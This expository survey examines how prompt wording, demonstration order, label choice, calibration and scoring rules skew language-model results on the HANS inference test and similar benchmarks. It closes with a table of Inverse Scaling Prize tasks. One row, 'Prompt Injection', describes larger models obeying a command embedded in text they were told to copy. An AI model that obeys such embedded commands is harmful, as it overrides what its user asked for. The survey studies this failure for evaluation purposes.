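Common token bias is a model's tendency to answer with words that are frequent in its pretraining text. In the topic test, each label was correct equally often, but GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

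Together, these biases often amount to a simple shift in the probabilities. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave most film reviews a high probability of being positive, so the usual 50% threshold produced many false positives. Raising the threshold to 68% gave 94% accuracy, which shows that the model separated positive reviews from negative ones better than its accuracy at 50% suggested.

### Correcting for answer bias

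To estimate the shift without labelled data, Zhao and colleagues keep the prompt as it is and replace the test item with an empty input, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give every label the same probability. The correction divides each label's probability on the item by its probability on the empty input, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

corrected P(*w*) = (1/*Z*) × P(*w* | item) / P(*w* | empty input)

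where *Z* is the sum of these ratios over all the label words.

Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.4 on the HANS item "The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors." On the empty input, it gives "True" 0.7 and "False" 0.3. Then

"True": 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86

"False": 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33

After rescaling, "True" has a probability of 0.39 and "False" 0.61, so the answer changes to "False", which is correct. With two labels, this correction is the same as raising the threshold for "True" from 0.5 to 0.7. The answer changes because "True" was less likely with the item than without it.

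Zhao and colleagues tried the correction on two inference tests, CB (three labels) and RTE (two labels). Each cell gives the accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 before and after calibration.

| Test | No demonstrations | One | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 30% / 48% | 51% / 52% | 45% / 61% | 60% / 65% |
| RTE | 58% / 58% | 63% / 63% | 59% / 60% | 66% / 66% |

Calibration helped a good deal on CB and hardly at all on RTE. It can recover accuracy lost to a badly placed threshold, but it can't help a model tell the classes apart.

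On HANS, replacing both the premise and the hypothesis with "N/A" creates a pair with full overlap. A model that follows the overlap heuristics may then favour "True" on this empty input, and the correction would remove some of the behaviour that HANS is supposed to measure.

An estimate of answer bias from real items may also include the effect of a heuristic. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) averages each label's log probability over about 100 items, with equal numbers from each class, and subtracts that average on the test items. This raised the accuracy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on MNLI from 49% to 59%, and that of its instruction-tuned version from 60% to 64%. But if the 100 items came from HANS, all of them would have full word overlap, and the average would include any tendency to answer "True" because of that overlap. Calibration on HANS items can show how well a model such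 as MT-NLG separates the two classes, but not whether it had an answer bias or a heuristic.

HANS's label names pose another problem, because "non-entailment" is longer than "entailment". *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes calibration that uses only a long label's first token and proposes calibrating the whole label instead.

### The order of the demonstrations

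Zhao and colleagues also found that changing the order of four demonstrations could move GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews from 54.3% to 93.4%. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) studied this more systematically in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*. They tried the 24 possible orders of each set of four demonstrations on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of six sizes, though they could afford only 12 orders per set for the largest. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy on film reviews and others about 50%, which is chance.

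The table shows the mean score and standard deviation for the two GPT-3 models. Subj asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective.

| Task | GPT-3 2.7B | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 78.0 ± 10.7 | 93.9 ± 0.6 |
| Subj | 49.1 ± 2.9 | 71.2 ± 7.3 |
| CB | 50.4 ± 0.7 | 75.1 ± 5.1 |
| RTE | 48.6 ± 1.9 | 70.8 ± 2.8 |

Increasing model size nearly removed the variation between example orders on film reviews, but increased it on the other three tasks. On those tasks, the smaller model did no better than always giving the most common answer, so a bad order could hardly lower its scores.

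An order that works well for one model may work poorly for another. Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy for each model, and the correlation between the rankings for the two GPT-3 models was 0.05. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next largest. Label patterns didn't transfer between models either, so a tester can't predict the effect of ending on a negative review, for example.

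With most of the bad orders, the model gave nearly every review the same label. Calibration raised accuracy considerably, but accuracy still varied a lot between orders, so order must affect more than the threshold for choosing a label. On HANS, giving nearly every example the same label would produce near-perfect accuracy on one class and near-zero on the other, even in a model that could do the task with a better prompt.

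Order effects are smaller in more recent models but persist. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, from Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to Gemma 3 with 27 billion, plus GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5. The study used ten sets of demonstrations, each in ten orders, on topic classification, general knowledge and mathematics. Reordering the same examples produced an average standard deviation in accuracy of 2.0 points, which implies a gap of about 6 points between the best and worst of ten orders. Changing the examples had only a slightly larger effect, at 2.3 points.

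Within the Qwen family, the figure for reordering the examples fell from 2.2 points for the smallest model to 1.2 for the 7-billion-parameter model. For GPT-5 nano it was 2.3, higher than for most of the open models. Li and colleagues did not test any inference datasets or the largest commercial models. As in 2021, good orders were specific to their setting, and the best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another.

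*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) partly explains how the order of examples can have little effect on average but still matter in particular prompts. In the small models it examines, the parts that look up relevant demonstrations favour later ones, giving the last position roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of the first. Other parts have the opposite effect. With twelve demonstrations, the two effects cancelled out on average, so shuffling did not change the mean. Within a given prompt, however, a relevant example still counted for more if it came late.

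The position of the whole block of demonstrations in the prompt also affects a model's answers. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, tested different positions with ten open models. Putting the block at the start gave the most stable answers and raised accuracy by up to 6 points. Putting it at the end of the user's message changed over 30% of answers on question-answering tasks without making them more accurate.

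### Random, flipped and meaningless labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones. It tested six models, the largest of them the base version of GPT-3, on 26 datasets, including inference tests. With 16 demonstrations, random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. The drop should have been much larger if the models had learned the task from the demonstrations.

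Min, Lyu and colleagues found that other changes lowered scores more. Swapping the example inputs for unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of their setups. Replacing the label words with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under the usual scoring rule. They concluded that demonstrations help mostly by showing the model which labels exist, what the inputs look like and how the prompt is laid out.

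*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) seems to contradict this. In its main experiment, the demonstrations have flipped labels, so positive reviews are labeled "negative" and vice versa. The scoring still uses the true labels, so a model that follows the demonstrations will score below 50%. With 16 demonstrations per class, text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all labels flipped, so it followed the flipped labels on more than three quarters of the items. Google's base model PaLM fell as low as 31%. Smaller models mostly stayed at or above 50%, as did every size of GPT-3.

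The two results conflict less than they appear to. When a task has two labels, random labelling leaves about half of the demonstrations correct, so they contain no consistent rule and a model does best to rely on what it learned in training. Flipped labels, by contrast, follow a consistent rule. The models also differed. The largest one in the 2022 experiments was the base GPT-3, which didn't reverse its answers in the 2023 experiments either. The later results rule out the broad claim that language models ignore the labels in their demonstrations. There was already some evidence against that claim in 2022, when GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 10 points on classification after Min, Lyu and colleagues made every label wrong.

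Meaningless labels, such as "foo" and "bar", test the same ability without a conflict. The model can't rely on the words' meanings, so it has to learn from the demonstrations what each label stands for. Large models lost little accuracy from this change, while small ones lost a lot. On RTE, PaLM scored around chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above chance with 540 billion.

Instruction tuning had a mixed effect. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, did better than PaLM with meaningless labels, by 9.6 points at the smallest size. With flipped labels, however, no version scored below chance, as it would have if it had followed them. The 2023 paper infers that instruction tuning improves learning from demonstrations but strengthens reliance on the meaning of label words even more. This can't hold for every kind of instruction tuning, because text-davinci-002 was also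 instruction-tuned and readily followed flipped labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) trained models on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels, which restored much of the ability to follow flipped labels.

Small instruction-tuned models still struggle with this. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct eight demonstrations with the three inference labels rotated, so that entailment pairs carried the label "neutral", and so on. Accuracy on MNLI was 59%, compared with 78% for correct demonstrations, but only 27% of the answers matched the rotated labels. Random guessing would have matched a third of them. The wrong labels did damage without teaching the new rule. (The paper's main measure, which is zero for every model, is no evidence of this. It counts answers that match both the true label and the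 rotated one, which is impossible.)

The outcome also depends on the task. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with just over a billion parameters learned flipped labels on some tasks. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that prompting alone failed badly when "Yes" and "No" were swapped in a navigation puzzle, while fine-tuning performed much better.

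### Separating answer bias from an overlap heuristic

To see why HANS can't distinguish answer bias from a heuristic, suppose that a model's preference for "True" over "False", measured in log odds, is a sum of three parts:

score = *a* + *o* × overlap + *g*

Here *a* is the model's answer bias, *o* is the effect of word overlap, and *g* is the evidence from the grammar, which should be positive for entailment items and negative for the rest. The model answers "True" when the score is above zero. Overlap is 1 for every HANS item, so the score is always (*a* + *o*) + *g*. For the same *g*, a model with *a* = 2 and *o* = 0 therefore gives the same answers on HANS as a model with *a* = 0 and *o* = 2.

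One control is to swap the answers, so that "True" stands for non-entailment. Another is to give the model pairs from both classes that share few words. A tester needs both controls because there is a third possible explanation, which is that the model may accept inferences too readily, whatever word stands for acceptance and however few words the sentences share. A hypothetical model gets 95% of the entailment items and 35% of the non-entailment items right, and so answers "entailment" 80% of the time. The table shows how often it would answer "entailment" under each explanation.

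| Explanation | HANS | HANS, answers swapped | Low-overlap pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the word "True" | 80% | 20% | well above half |
| Accepts inferences too readily | 80% | 80% | well above half |
| Follows word overlap | 80% | 80% | about half or less |

A tester can identify a preference for a word with the swap and a response to overlap with the low-overlap pairs. If the tester has the probabilities, the swap can also be used to estimate the bias. The score for entailment is *a* + *o* + *g* in the original version and −*a* + *o* + *g* in the swapped one, so averaging the two removes *a*.

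*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives the example of a small model, Phi-3 mini, that was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off. The model correctly chose option A, "heat", but it still chose A when "heat" was moved to B, C and D in turn. Without the reordered versions, its first answer would have counted as evidence of knowledge.

If the tester swaps only the labels of the demonstrations, the test becomes a flipped-label experiment, and the model may stick to the ordinary meanings of the words. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) therefore reverses both the description of the labels and the demonstrations in its tests of rating scales. For HANS, a tester could use the letters A and B as labels and swap their meanings, or reverse the question.

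The low-overlap pairs should resemble HANS in everything except overlap, because answer bias varies from one setting to another. When Bhatt and Ivanova applied a correction from one model or prompt to another, it kept most of its benefit in only about 10% of cases. When only the dataset changed, it did so in 22%. Song and colleagues also describe a bias from a task's vocabulary, in which even random words from the dataset push a model towards one label. So the low-overlap pairs should be about lawyers and doctors, as the HANS pairs are. "The doctors visited the lawyer" could be paired with "Some physicians called on an attorney", which follows from it, and with "A senator danced", which doesn't.

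Even then, low overlap may push a model towards "non-entailment", as it did with BERT on SNLI. The comparison therefore measures the full effect of overlap, including any tendency to reject a hypothesis because it uses words that are not in the premise.

### Answer bias in models from 2025 and 2026

The 2021 biases don't reliably predict which answer a newer model will favour. Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 open models on SNLI and MNLI with the digits 0, 1 and 2 as labels. Their prompt had two demonstrations, labelled 0 and then 2, but the models strongly favoured 1, which the prompt defined as "neutral". Llama 3.1 8B never answered 2, although the last demonstration had that label. A third of its answers would have to change to make the labels equally common, as they are in the data. For the instruction-tuned version, the figure was 31% on SNLI and 22% on MNLI. Larger models were usually less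 biased than smaller ones. Without swapping the digits' meanings, one can't tell whether the models preferred the digit 1 or were too cautious about inferences.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found, however, that models tended to answer "no" rather than "yes" in English, German and Polish, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, ran something close to the swap control on 29 models. Their items test inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". For example, "Savir must be at the party" makes it probable that he is there, but "Savir might be at the party" doesn't. Each question has a plain form ("Is it true that ...?") and a reversed form ("Is it false that ...?") with the opposite correct answer. They turned off written reasoning where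 they could. The table shows accuracy for four of the models.

| Model | Plain, valid | Plain, invalid | Reversed, valid | Reversed, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7% | 3.0% | 16.0% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1% | 88.7% | 71.0% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.0% | 76.2% | 24.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 98.0% | 76.1% | 37.2% |

On the plain questions, Qwen3 0.6B accepted nearly every inference, as BERT did on HANS. The reversed questions show that it was simply answering "Yes", since it also agreed that 84% of the valid conclusions were false, where an overlap heuristic would have produced "No". GPT-5.4-mini tended to answer "No" on the plain questions, while Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 were about equally accurate on both classes.

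Hasan and colleagues score each model by the lower of its accuracies on questions where "Yes" is correct and questions where "No" is correct. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50%. These scores probably understate how well the stronger models do, because the benchmark can mark a reasonable answer wrong. If we know only that Savir might come to the party, we can't conclude that he probably will, but we can't conclude that this is false either. "No" is therefore a reasonable answer to "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?", but the benchmark counts it as wrong. The version that asks whether a conclusion is "valid" or "invalid" avoids this problem, and Gemma 4 scored about 100% on it.

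Some of the reversed questions were also ambiguous. Opus 4.7 got 78% right when they used "incorrect" or "invalid" but only 21% when they used "not correct" or "not valid", which can sound like a request for agreement. A swap control for HANS would need a clear reversal such as "Is it invalid to conclude that ...?"

Reasoning models that are very accurate at a task show little of this bias. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight of them on the American law-school admission test. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two others got 97% to 99% of 1,037 questions right, and shuffling the answer options did not meaningfully affect performance. But when a model makes so few errors, a bias would be hard to detect. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites Tamba's tests of four commercial models, which detected a preference for certain option positions only when accuracy was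 between about 60% and 95%. The 2025 HANS scores for prompted models, from 73% to 89%, all fall in that range.

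## Prompt wording, format and the scoring of answers

Two testers can give a model the same items, demonstrations and label words and still get different scores if they word the instruction, lay out the prompt or interpret the answers differently. On HANS, any of these choices could shift the recorded answers towards or away from "entailment", and so change how much the model seems to rely on overlap.

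### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

If a model uses the meaning of an instruction, it should do worse when the instruction describes the wrong task. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this on RTE with more than 30 prompts. Some prompts described the inference task ("Are we justified in saying that ...?"). Mildly misleading prompts described a related task ("Can that be paraphrased as ...?"), and extremely misleading prompts described an unrelated one ("Is this French?"). Other prompts had either an irrelevant sentence about zoning or cookery between the premise and hypothesis, or no text there at all.

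Webson and Pavlick tested ALBERT, a relative of BERT with 235 million parameters; T5, in sizes from 770 million to 11 billion parameters; T0, an instruction-tuned version of T5 with 3 or 11 billion; T0++, a version of the larger T0 tuned on more datasets; and the base GPT-3 model, with 175 billion. They included 16 demonstrations in GPT-3's prompt and fine-tuned the other models on a few labelled pairs in the format of each prompt. The table shows median accuracy for three of the models.

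| Text in the prompt | ALBERT, 32 pairs | T0 3B, 32 pairs | GPT-3, 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good instruction | 70% | 75% | 65% |
| Mildly misleading | 65% | 75% | 65% |
| Extremely misleading | 71% | 73% | 62% |
| Irrelevant sentence | 73% | 76% | 61% |
| Nothing | 63% | 70% | below 50% |

The models learned about as fast with an irrelevant sentence as with a good instruction, and often did nearly as well with a misleading one. A clear instruction barely reduced the number of examples they needed, though it should have helped even if labelled pairs show what the task is regardless of the instruction.

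Punctuation explains part of the result. The irrelevant prompts put the hypothesis in quotation marks with a question mark after it, as a good instruction would. When Webson and Pavlick removed these marks, ALBERT and T0 did much worse with the irrelevant prompts but no worse with the good ones. The marks may have been enough to identify the hypothesis as the text to judge.

With no examples at all, only the instruction-tuned models did much better than chance. Averaging the published scores for each kind of prompt gives a different picture from the fine-tuning results:

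| Text in the prompt, no examples | T0 3B | T0 11B | T0++ 11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good instruction | 66% | 76% | 82% |
| Mildly misleading | 65% | 71% | 73% |
| Extremely misleading | 65% | 61% | 64% |
| Irrelevant sentence | 61% | 63% | 58% |

The instruction made little difference to the smallest model and a large difference to T0++. Webson and Pavlick stress the most striking pair of prompts. T0++ scored 78% when the prompt asked whether the text was grammatical, about the same as with "Are we justified in saying ...?" But when the prompt asked whether the text was French, T0++ scored 48%. A model that took that question literally and always answered "no" would score 47%, so T0++ may simply have been doing that. By 2021, then, more instruction tuning was already making models respond more to the meaning of the instruction, though not reliably.

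Two of the mildly misleading prompts asked about shared words, for example "Do most of the above words appear in the following passage?" On HANS, a model that answered this question literally would say "yes" to every item, and its scores would match those of a model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic. In a preliminary test on HANS, ALBERT did about equally well after training with good and irrelevant prompts, but worse after training with misleading ones, especially on non-entailed lexical overlap items.

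The label words mattered more than the instruction. With 32 training pairs, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered ALBERT's score by 22 points. T0 also learned faster from a misleading instruction with "yes" and "no" as labels than from a good instruction with "cat" and "dog".

### Colons, capitals and spacing

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of the prompt and kept its meaning, its demonstrations and their order fixed. They wrote a small grammar of formats that varies the capitalization of field names such as "Premise", the separator after them, the spacing between fields and the numbering of options. For instance, "Premise: ..." might become "PREMISE:: ...".

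One study tested ten randomly chosen prompt formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and measured the spread, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for Llama 2 13B. The spread persisted with more demonstrations, larger models and instruction tuning. On one inference task, accuracy across 320 formats ranged from 41% to 52% for Llama 2 70B and from 44% to 47% for GPT-3.5.

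In one task tested by Sclar and colleagues, the scoring rule determined whether colons in the prompt raised or lowered accuracy. The model had to sort passages by the type of stereotype they involved. When scoring compared the probabilities of the permitted answers, accuracy was 4% with the fields written as "passage:" and "answer:", and 83% without the colons. When scoring checked whether the model's output began with the right answer, accuracy was 61% with the colons and 33% without.

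Checking the output also generally produced larger spreads, with medians between 12 and 28 points depending on the model. Many low scores came from outputs that matched none of the permitted answers. For the Falcon models, accuracy across tasks and formats correlated at 0.93 or more with the share of outputs that matched any permitted answer, right or wrong.

The reported spreads between the best and worst formats overstate the risk for a tester who picks one reasonable format. Across 500 formats, the standard deviation for a typical task was about 4 points, so most formats gave similar scores and a few gave very different ones. The spread grows as more formats are tested, because each one could produce a new highest or lowest score. Going from 10 formats to 20 would widen it by at least 5 points for about 17% of tasks.

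Even moderate score differences between prompt formats are a problem when comparing models. When either Llama 2 13B or 70B beat the other by at least 2 points with one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model would win by at least 2 points with another format. In about three quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. Testers can't avoid this by finding a format that suits every model, because when one format beat another on one model, it also did so on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time.

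### 1,536 ways to run the same test

After comparing ordinary and challenge demonstrations, Weber and colleagues ran a second experiment that varied many parts of the prompt at once. They tested the LLaMA and Alpaca models on 600 ANLI items in 1,536 set-ups. The set-ups varied the models' size and instruction tuning, along with factors such as the number of demonstrations (two or five), the mix of labels, the use of calibration, and the wording of the question about the test item.

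They measured how much each choice changed accuracy, and also how much it changed the answers themselves. For the answers they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two sets of answers for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when all the answers match and 0 when they match no more often than chance would produce. A hypothetical HANS result shows why this is worth knowing. With prompt 1, a model gets all the entailment items and half of the non-entailment items right. With prompt 2, it gets half of the entailment items and all the non-entailment items right. Accuracy is 75% both times, but the two prompts give the same answer on only half of the items. The model answers "entailment" 75% of the time with prompt 1 and 25% with prompt 2, so

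chance agreement = 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375

κ = (0.5 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.2

Weber and colleagues computed kappa only on items that the model got right in at least one of the two set-ups, so that items it always failed would not count as agreement. (In this example, that is every item.)

The wording of the final question had the largest effect on accuracy at every model size. It was also among the least stable factors, because its effect depended on many of the other choices. Even two wordings with similar accuracy often produced different answers. The paper's introduction calls it the most volatile factor, but calibration had more significant interactions by the paper's own count. The wording used in the demonstrations hardly mattered. Larger and instruction-tuned models gave more consistent answers, but the large models' accuracy still ranged from below chance to 67% across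 set-ups.

Two features of the design probably inflate the effect of wording. Weber and colleagues first tried 15 wordings on the same models and kept the two best and two worst, which made a large difference between them likely. They did not select the settings of other factors this way. The wordings also came with their own answer words. One of the best ended in "Yes, no, or maybe?" and one of the worst in "guaranteed, possible, or impossible?", so the answer words may explain some of the effect.

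One of the two worst wordings asked the model to decide whether the hypothesis "is definitely correct, incorrect, or inconclusive", using only the premise and "what you know about the world". Webson and Pavlick had used nearly the same sentence with "yes" and "no" as the answers, and it was among their best prompts for the T0 models. The two studies also used different datasets, but the contrast fits Sclar and colleagues' finding that a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another.

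### Correct answers that the scoring rule misses

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of newer models' apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how testers score the answers. They tested seven instruction-tuned models with 12 prompts on several benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

In one study, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when it was scored by the probabilities of the answer options. When the model instead wrote its answer freely and another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether it matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points, around a mean of 90%.

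This may happen because several of the prompts tell the model to reply in a phrase such as "Option [choice]", so a model that follows the instruction will start with "Option". Suppose it gives "Option" a probability of 0.97, "A" 0.004 and "C" 0.002. A rule that compares only the letters' probabilities will record A, even if the model would have gone on to write "Option C". Four of the 12 prompts number the options instead of lettering them, which causes the same problem if the rule still looks for letters. Gemma's lowest score, 25%, is what random guessing would give on four options.

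On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a program that recognizes equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as those from Gemini, so the remedy does not require a judge model. The problem also affects older models. For Llama 2 7B Chat, judging free answers reduced the standard deviation from 14 points to 2 and raised mean accuracy from 37% to 56%.

Failure to answer in the expected form better explains the results that Sclar and colleagues got by checking outputs than those they got by comparing probabilities. Their prompts included demonstrations showing the form of the answer, and they changed the option labels consistently throughout the prompt. A model that has seen "Answer: B" will probably continue with a letter. Some of the spread they found across prompt formats is therefore likely to be a real change in which answer the model prefers.

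A model's average score can also stay stable across prompts while its answers to individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 prompts. Answers were right with some prompts and wrong with others for 14% of the questions on ARC-Challenge and 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. These changes largely cancel out in the average. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends measuring variation question by question. It also recommends counting only the questions that a model can answer with at least one prompt, because a question it always gets wrong looks perfectly stable.

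Judge models can also be unstable. In a small test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), rewording the judge's instructions changed which of two responses GPT-4.1-mini usually chose on 3 of 10 questions, and GPT-4o-mini on 2. But choosing the better response is harder than checking an answer against a key, and on ARC-Challenge Gemini agreed almost perfectly with the human markers.

### Does the objection apply to HANS?

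Scoring problems affect some HANS tests more than others. HANS has two answers, so a tester who asks for "Yes" or "No" and reads the reply hardly needs a judge to interpret it, and misread answers can't explain GPT-4o's errors in that format. Scores based on label probabilities are more vulnerable to scoring problems. In the MT-NLG tests without demonstrations, for instance, 30% of the probability went to words other than the two labels. Webson and Pavlick also noticed that GPT-3 often ranked "yes" above "no" but "No" above "Yes" for the same item, so a tester could reverse the recorded answer by capitalizing the label words.

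This kind of error is also harder to recognize on a two-label test. On a four-option test, if the probabilities of the answer letters carry no information, accuracy falls to about 25% and the tester will notice. On HANS, a model about to write "The hypothesis ..." still gives "True" and "False" some small probability each, and the more common word may score higher on nearly every item. If that word is "True", the model will seem to follow the overlap heuristics.

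Better scoring won't remove every effect of wording, because changing the wording can change the question. "Is it guaranteed true that ...?" is about strict entailment, while "Should we assume that ...?" is about what a reasonable reader would conclude. The two questions can have different answers on items such as the inference from "The managers heard the secretary resigned" to "The managers heard the secretary". Webson and Pavlick wrote prompts of both kinds with HANS in mind, but dropped the comparison once they saw how little the models distinguished even between sensible and absurd instructions. On RTE, where the distinction matters less, T0++ scored 82.3% with both prompts. If a current model accepted the inference with one prompt and rejected it with the other, most measures of prompt sensitivity would count it as inconsistent, even though both answers would be correct.

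### Evidence of sensitivity since 2025

Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Superfluous Instruction*, added phrases that should change nothing, such as "without generating unrelated text", to the instructions given to three models. They varied the noun in these phrases, using words common in the models' instruction-tuning data. With the standard instruction, FLAN-UL2 (20 billion parameters) scored 53% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Its accuracy fell by 1 point when the noun was "answers" and by 35 when it was "questions". The accuracy of the smallest model (3 billion parameters) hardly changed on this test.

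This is weaker evidence than it looks. Suzuki and colleagues counted only exact matches as correct, and the score of 18% is below the 25% that guessing would give on MMLU, so FLAN-UL2 may often have written something other than an option letter. The phrase may therefore have disrupted the format of its answers more than its choice of option. The models are also several generations old.

Mikami, Matsuoka and Yanaka (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?*, tested models on inference with nine prompts and 4,304 template-based items. Accuracy varied with the prompt for all the models, which included GPT-4o and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Models often wrongly inferred "Taro is heavy" from "Taro is heavier than Hanako". Mikami and colleagues tentatively link this error to reliance on word overlap, which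 the HANS challenge set was designed to detect.

Answer bias could produce the same mistake, and overlap doesn't explain all the errors. In another Japanese comparative construction, with *izyoo-ni*, "Taro is heavier than Hanako" does imply that Hanako is heavy. The hypothesis again reuses the premise's words, so the overlap heuristic would give the right answer. But GPT-4o got only 5% of such items right, even after seeing a solved example from the same template.

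The clearest sign that wording still matters for recent large models is that Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble with the ambiguous phrase "not valid" in the 2026 test by Hasan and colleagues. Much of the other work from 2026 is about measurement. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), for instance, compares 12 prompts by measuring how often a model answers the same question correctly with one prompt and incorrectly with another, averaged over all pairs of prompts. For the hypothetical model that scored 75% on HANS with each of two prompts, this measure would be 0.5, while the spread in accuracy would be zero.

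### What a HANS report should state

A single HANS score from a single prompt can't separate the model from the test set-up. Suppose a tester tries three wordings on a hypothetical model and gets these results:

| Question | Entailment items | Non-entailment items | Balanced accuracy | "Entailment" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can we infer that ...? | 96% | 62% | 79% | 67% |
| Is it guaranteed that ...? | 84% | 78% | 81% | 53% |
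| Is it true or false that ...? | 58% | 98% | 78% | 30% |

Balanced accuracy varies by only 3 points, which makes the model look stable even though the choice of prompt could change a tester's conclusion. A tester who used only the first question might report that the model still follows the overlap heuristics, while one who used only the third might report that it rejects too many valid inferences. A report should therefore include the full text of every prompt and both per-class accuracies for each. It should also state how often the model's answer to an item changed between prompts, since individual answers can change even when per-class accuracy stays the same.

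A report should describe the scoring rule in as much detail as the prompt. If the tester compares probabilities, the report should give the exact label words, including capitals and spaces, and the total probability the model assigned to them. If the tester reads written replies, the report should give the number that contained neither answer and explain how the tester counted them. Dropping these replies can make a model look better than it is, and counting them as non-entailment raises the score on the items that matter most, where the heuristic wrongly predicts entailment.

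The range of scores across prompts means little without the number of prompts, and a standard deviation is easier to compare between studies. Testers should choose the prompts before seeing the results, or choose them using separate items. Webson and Pavlick could reproduce GPT-3's published zero-shot score on RTE only with the exact published prompt. GPT-3 scored at chance with every other prompt they tried, including sensible ones.

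Taking 100 items from each of the 30 subcases in HANS gives 3,000 items, so testing ten prompts takes 30,000 answers, the same number as one pass through the whole set. The margin of error on each per-class accuracy would be about 2 points, smaller than many of the differences that changing the prompt has produced.

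## Tasks on which larger models follow a misleading cue

Larger models usually did better than smaller ones on HANS, and the Llama-2-Chat results that seemed to show the opposite were mixed. On some other tasks, accuracy clearly fell as models grew, a pattern called inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a contest to find such tasks, described in *Inverse Scaling*. Most of the winning tasks contain a misleading cue that a model needs some skill to pick up, so a small model may not be misled because it misses the cue.

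### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Entrants in the Inverse Scaling Prize contest each submitted a set of test items, along with results showing that larger GPT-3 models did worse on them. The contest received 99 submissions over two rounds, and 11 won third prizes of $5,000. The organizers awarded no second or grand prize because no entrant made a strong enough case that the failure would matter in real use.

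The organizers also ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, because an entrant could have chosen items that happened to suit the quirks of GPT-3. They tested six series of base models (GPT-2, GPT-3, OPT, Gopher, Chinchilla and an Anthropic series), each in four to nine sizes, with between 1.6 million and 280 billion parameters. They compared models by training compute, which rises with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, so a "larger" model here may only have been trained on more text.

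Swapping the labels on a set of simple true-or-false questions would be enough to produce inverse scaling, because better models would score lower. The organizers therefore had workers from Surge AI, a data-labelling company, answer at least 50 random items from each winning task. Their answers matched the labels 98% to 100% of the time, whereas crowdworkers averaged 76% on HANS. This makes difficulty for humans a much less plausible explanation for model errors on these tasks than on HANS.

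### Four proposed causes

McKenzie and colleagues sort the winning tasks by what they think makes larger models fail.

| Proposed cause | Task | Correct behaviour | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, mistakes included | Correct the mistake |
| Strong prior | Memo Trap | Give a famous phrase a new ending | Give the usual ending |
| Strong prior | Redefine | Use a new meaning for a symbol | Use the usual meaning |
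| Strong prior | Prompt Injection | Copy a sentence that contains a command | Obey the command |
| Unwanted imitation | Modus Tollens | Accept a valid inference | Reject it |
| Distractor task | Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Continue it |
| Distractor task | NeQA | Answer a negated question | Ignore the negation |
| Distractor task | Sig Figs | Round to significant figures | Round to decimal places |
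| Distractor task | Into the Unknown | Pick new, useful information | Pick information already given |
| Misleading demonstrations | Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | Judge it by its outcome |
| Misleading demonstrations | Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation | Copy the last answer |

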